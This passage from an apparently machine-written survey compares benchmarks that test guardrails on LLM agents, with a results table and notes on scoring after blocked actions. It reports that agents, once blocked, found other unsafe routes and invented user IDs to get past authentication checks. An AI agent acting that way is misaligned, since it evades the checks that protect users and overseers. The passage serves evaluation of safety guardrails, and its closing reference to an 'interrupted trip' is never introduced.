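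*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) scores each run by the computer's final state. It adds hazards to office and web tasks that an agent could already do. For example, an agent deleting YouTube entries from the browsing history must keep all the other entries. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the task and leaves the protected items intact. After the guardrail blocks an action, the agent gets two more attempts at that step. If the guardrail rejects both, the run ends and counts as unsuccessful.

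| Result of 45 runs | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 | 28 |
| Finished unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Ended after repeated blocks | 0 | 2 |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted one that had previously succeeded. The two halted runs get the same score, although one block prevented damage and the other prevented useful work. In a separate test, the guardrail judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly, so accuracy on single actions predicted its effect on whole tasks poorly, though 45 runs is a small sample.

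*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu et al., 2026) scores the final answer and compares the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. A blocked agent receives feedback and may try again. When its retries run out, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a human the full history. The guardrails rescued 19.9% of failed runs, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. But the tools return prepared responses, so there is no real half-finished state to inspect. An agent that found an equally acceptable route after a block would presumably lose marks for departing from the reference sequence.

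Scoring the steps after a block can reveal harm that is missed by counting blocks alone. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "verifier tax" in tests on customer-service tasks. After a guardrail blocked direct violations, agents found other unsafe paths, and some invented user IDs to get past authentication checks.

Scoring the final state can also show that blocking actions helps. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking incorrect changes to a database raised the share of completed tasks, because those changes would have silently made the tasks impossible to finish.

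Recordings of earlier runs don't show how agents react to blocks, and they may also lack necessary details. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used two existing security benchmarks to examine rules that span several steps. It concluded that enforcing such rules requires better records and protection against attackers who add false entries to them.

A more informative test would run each task twice from the same state, once with the guardrail and once without, and keep checking for a stated period after any block. For the interrupted trip, that period would have to last until Tuesday's departure.
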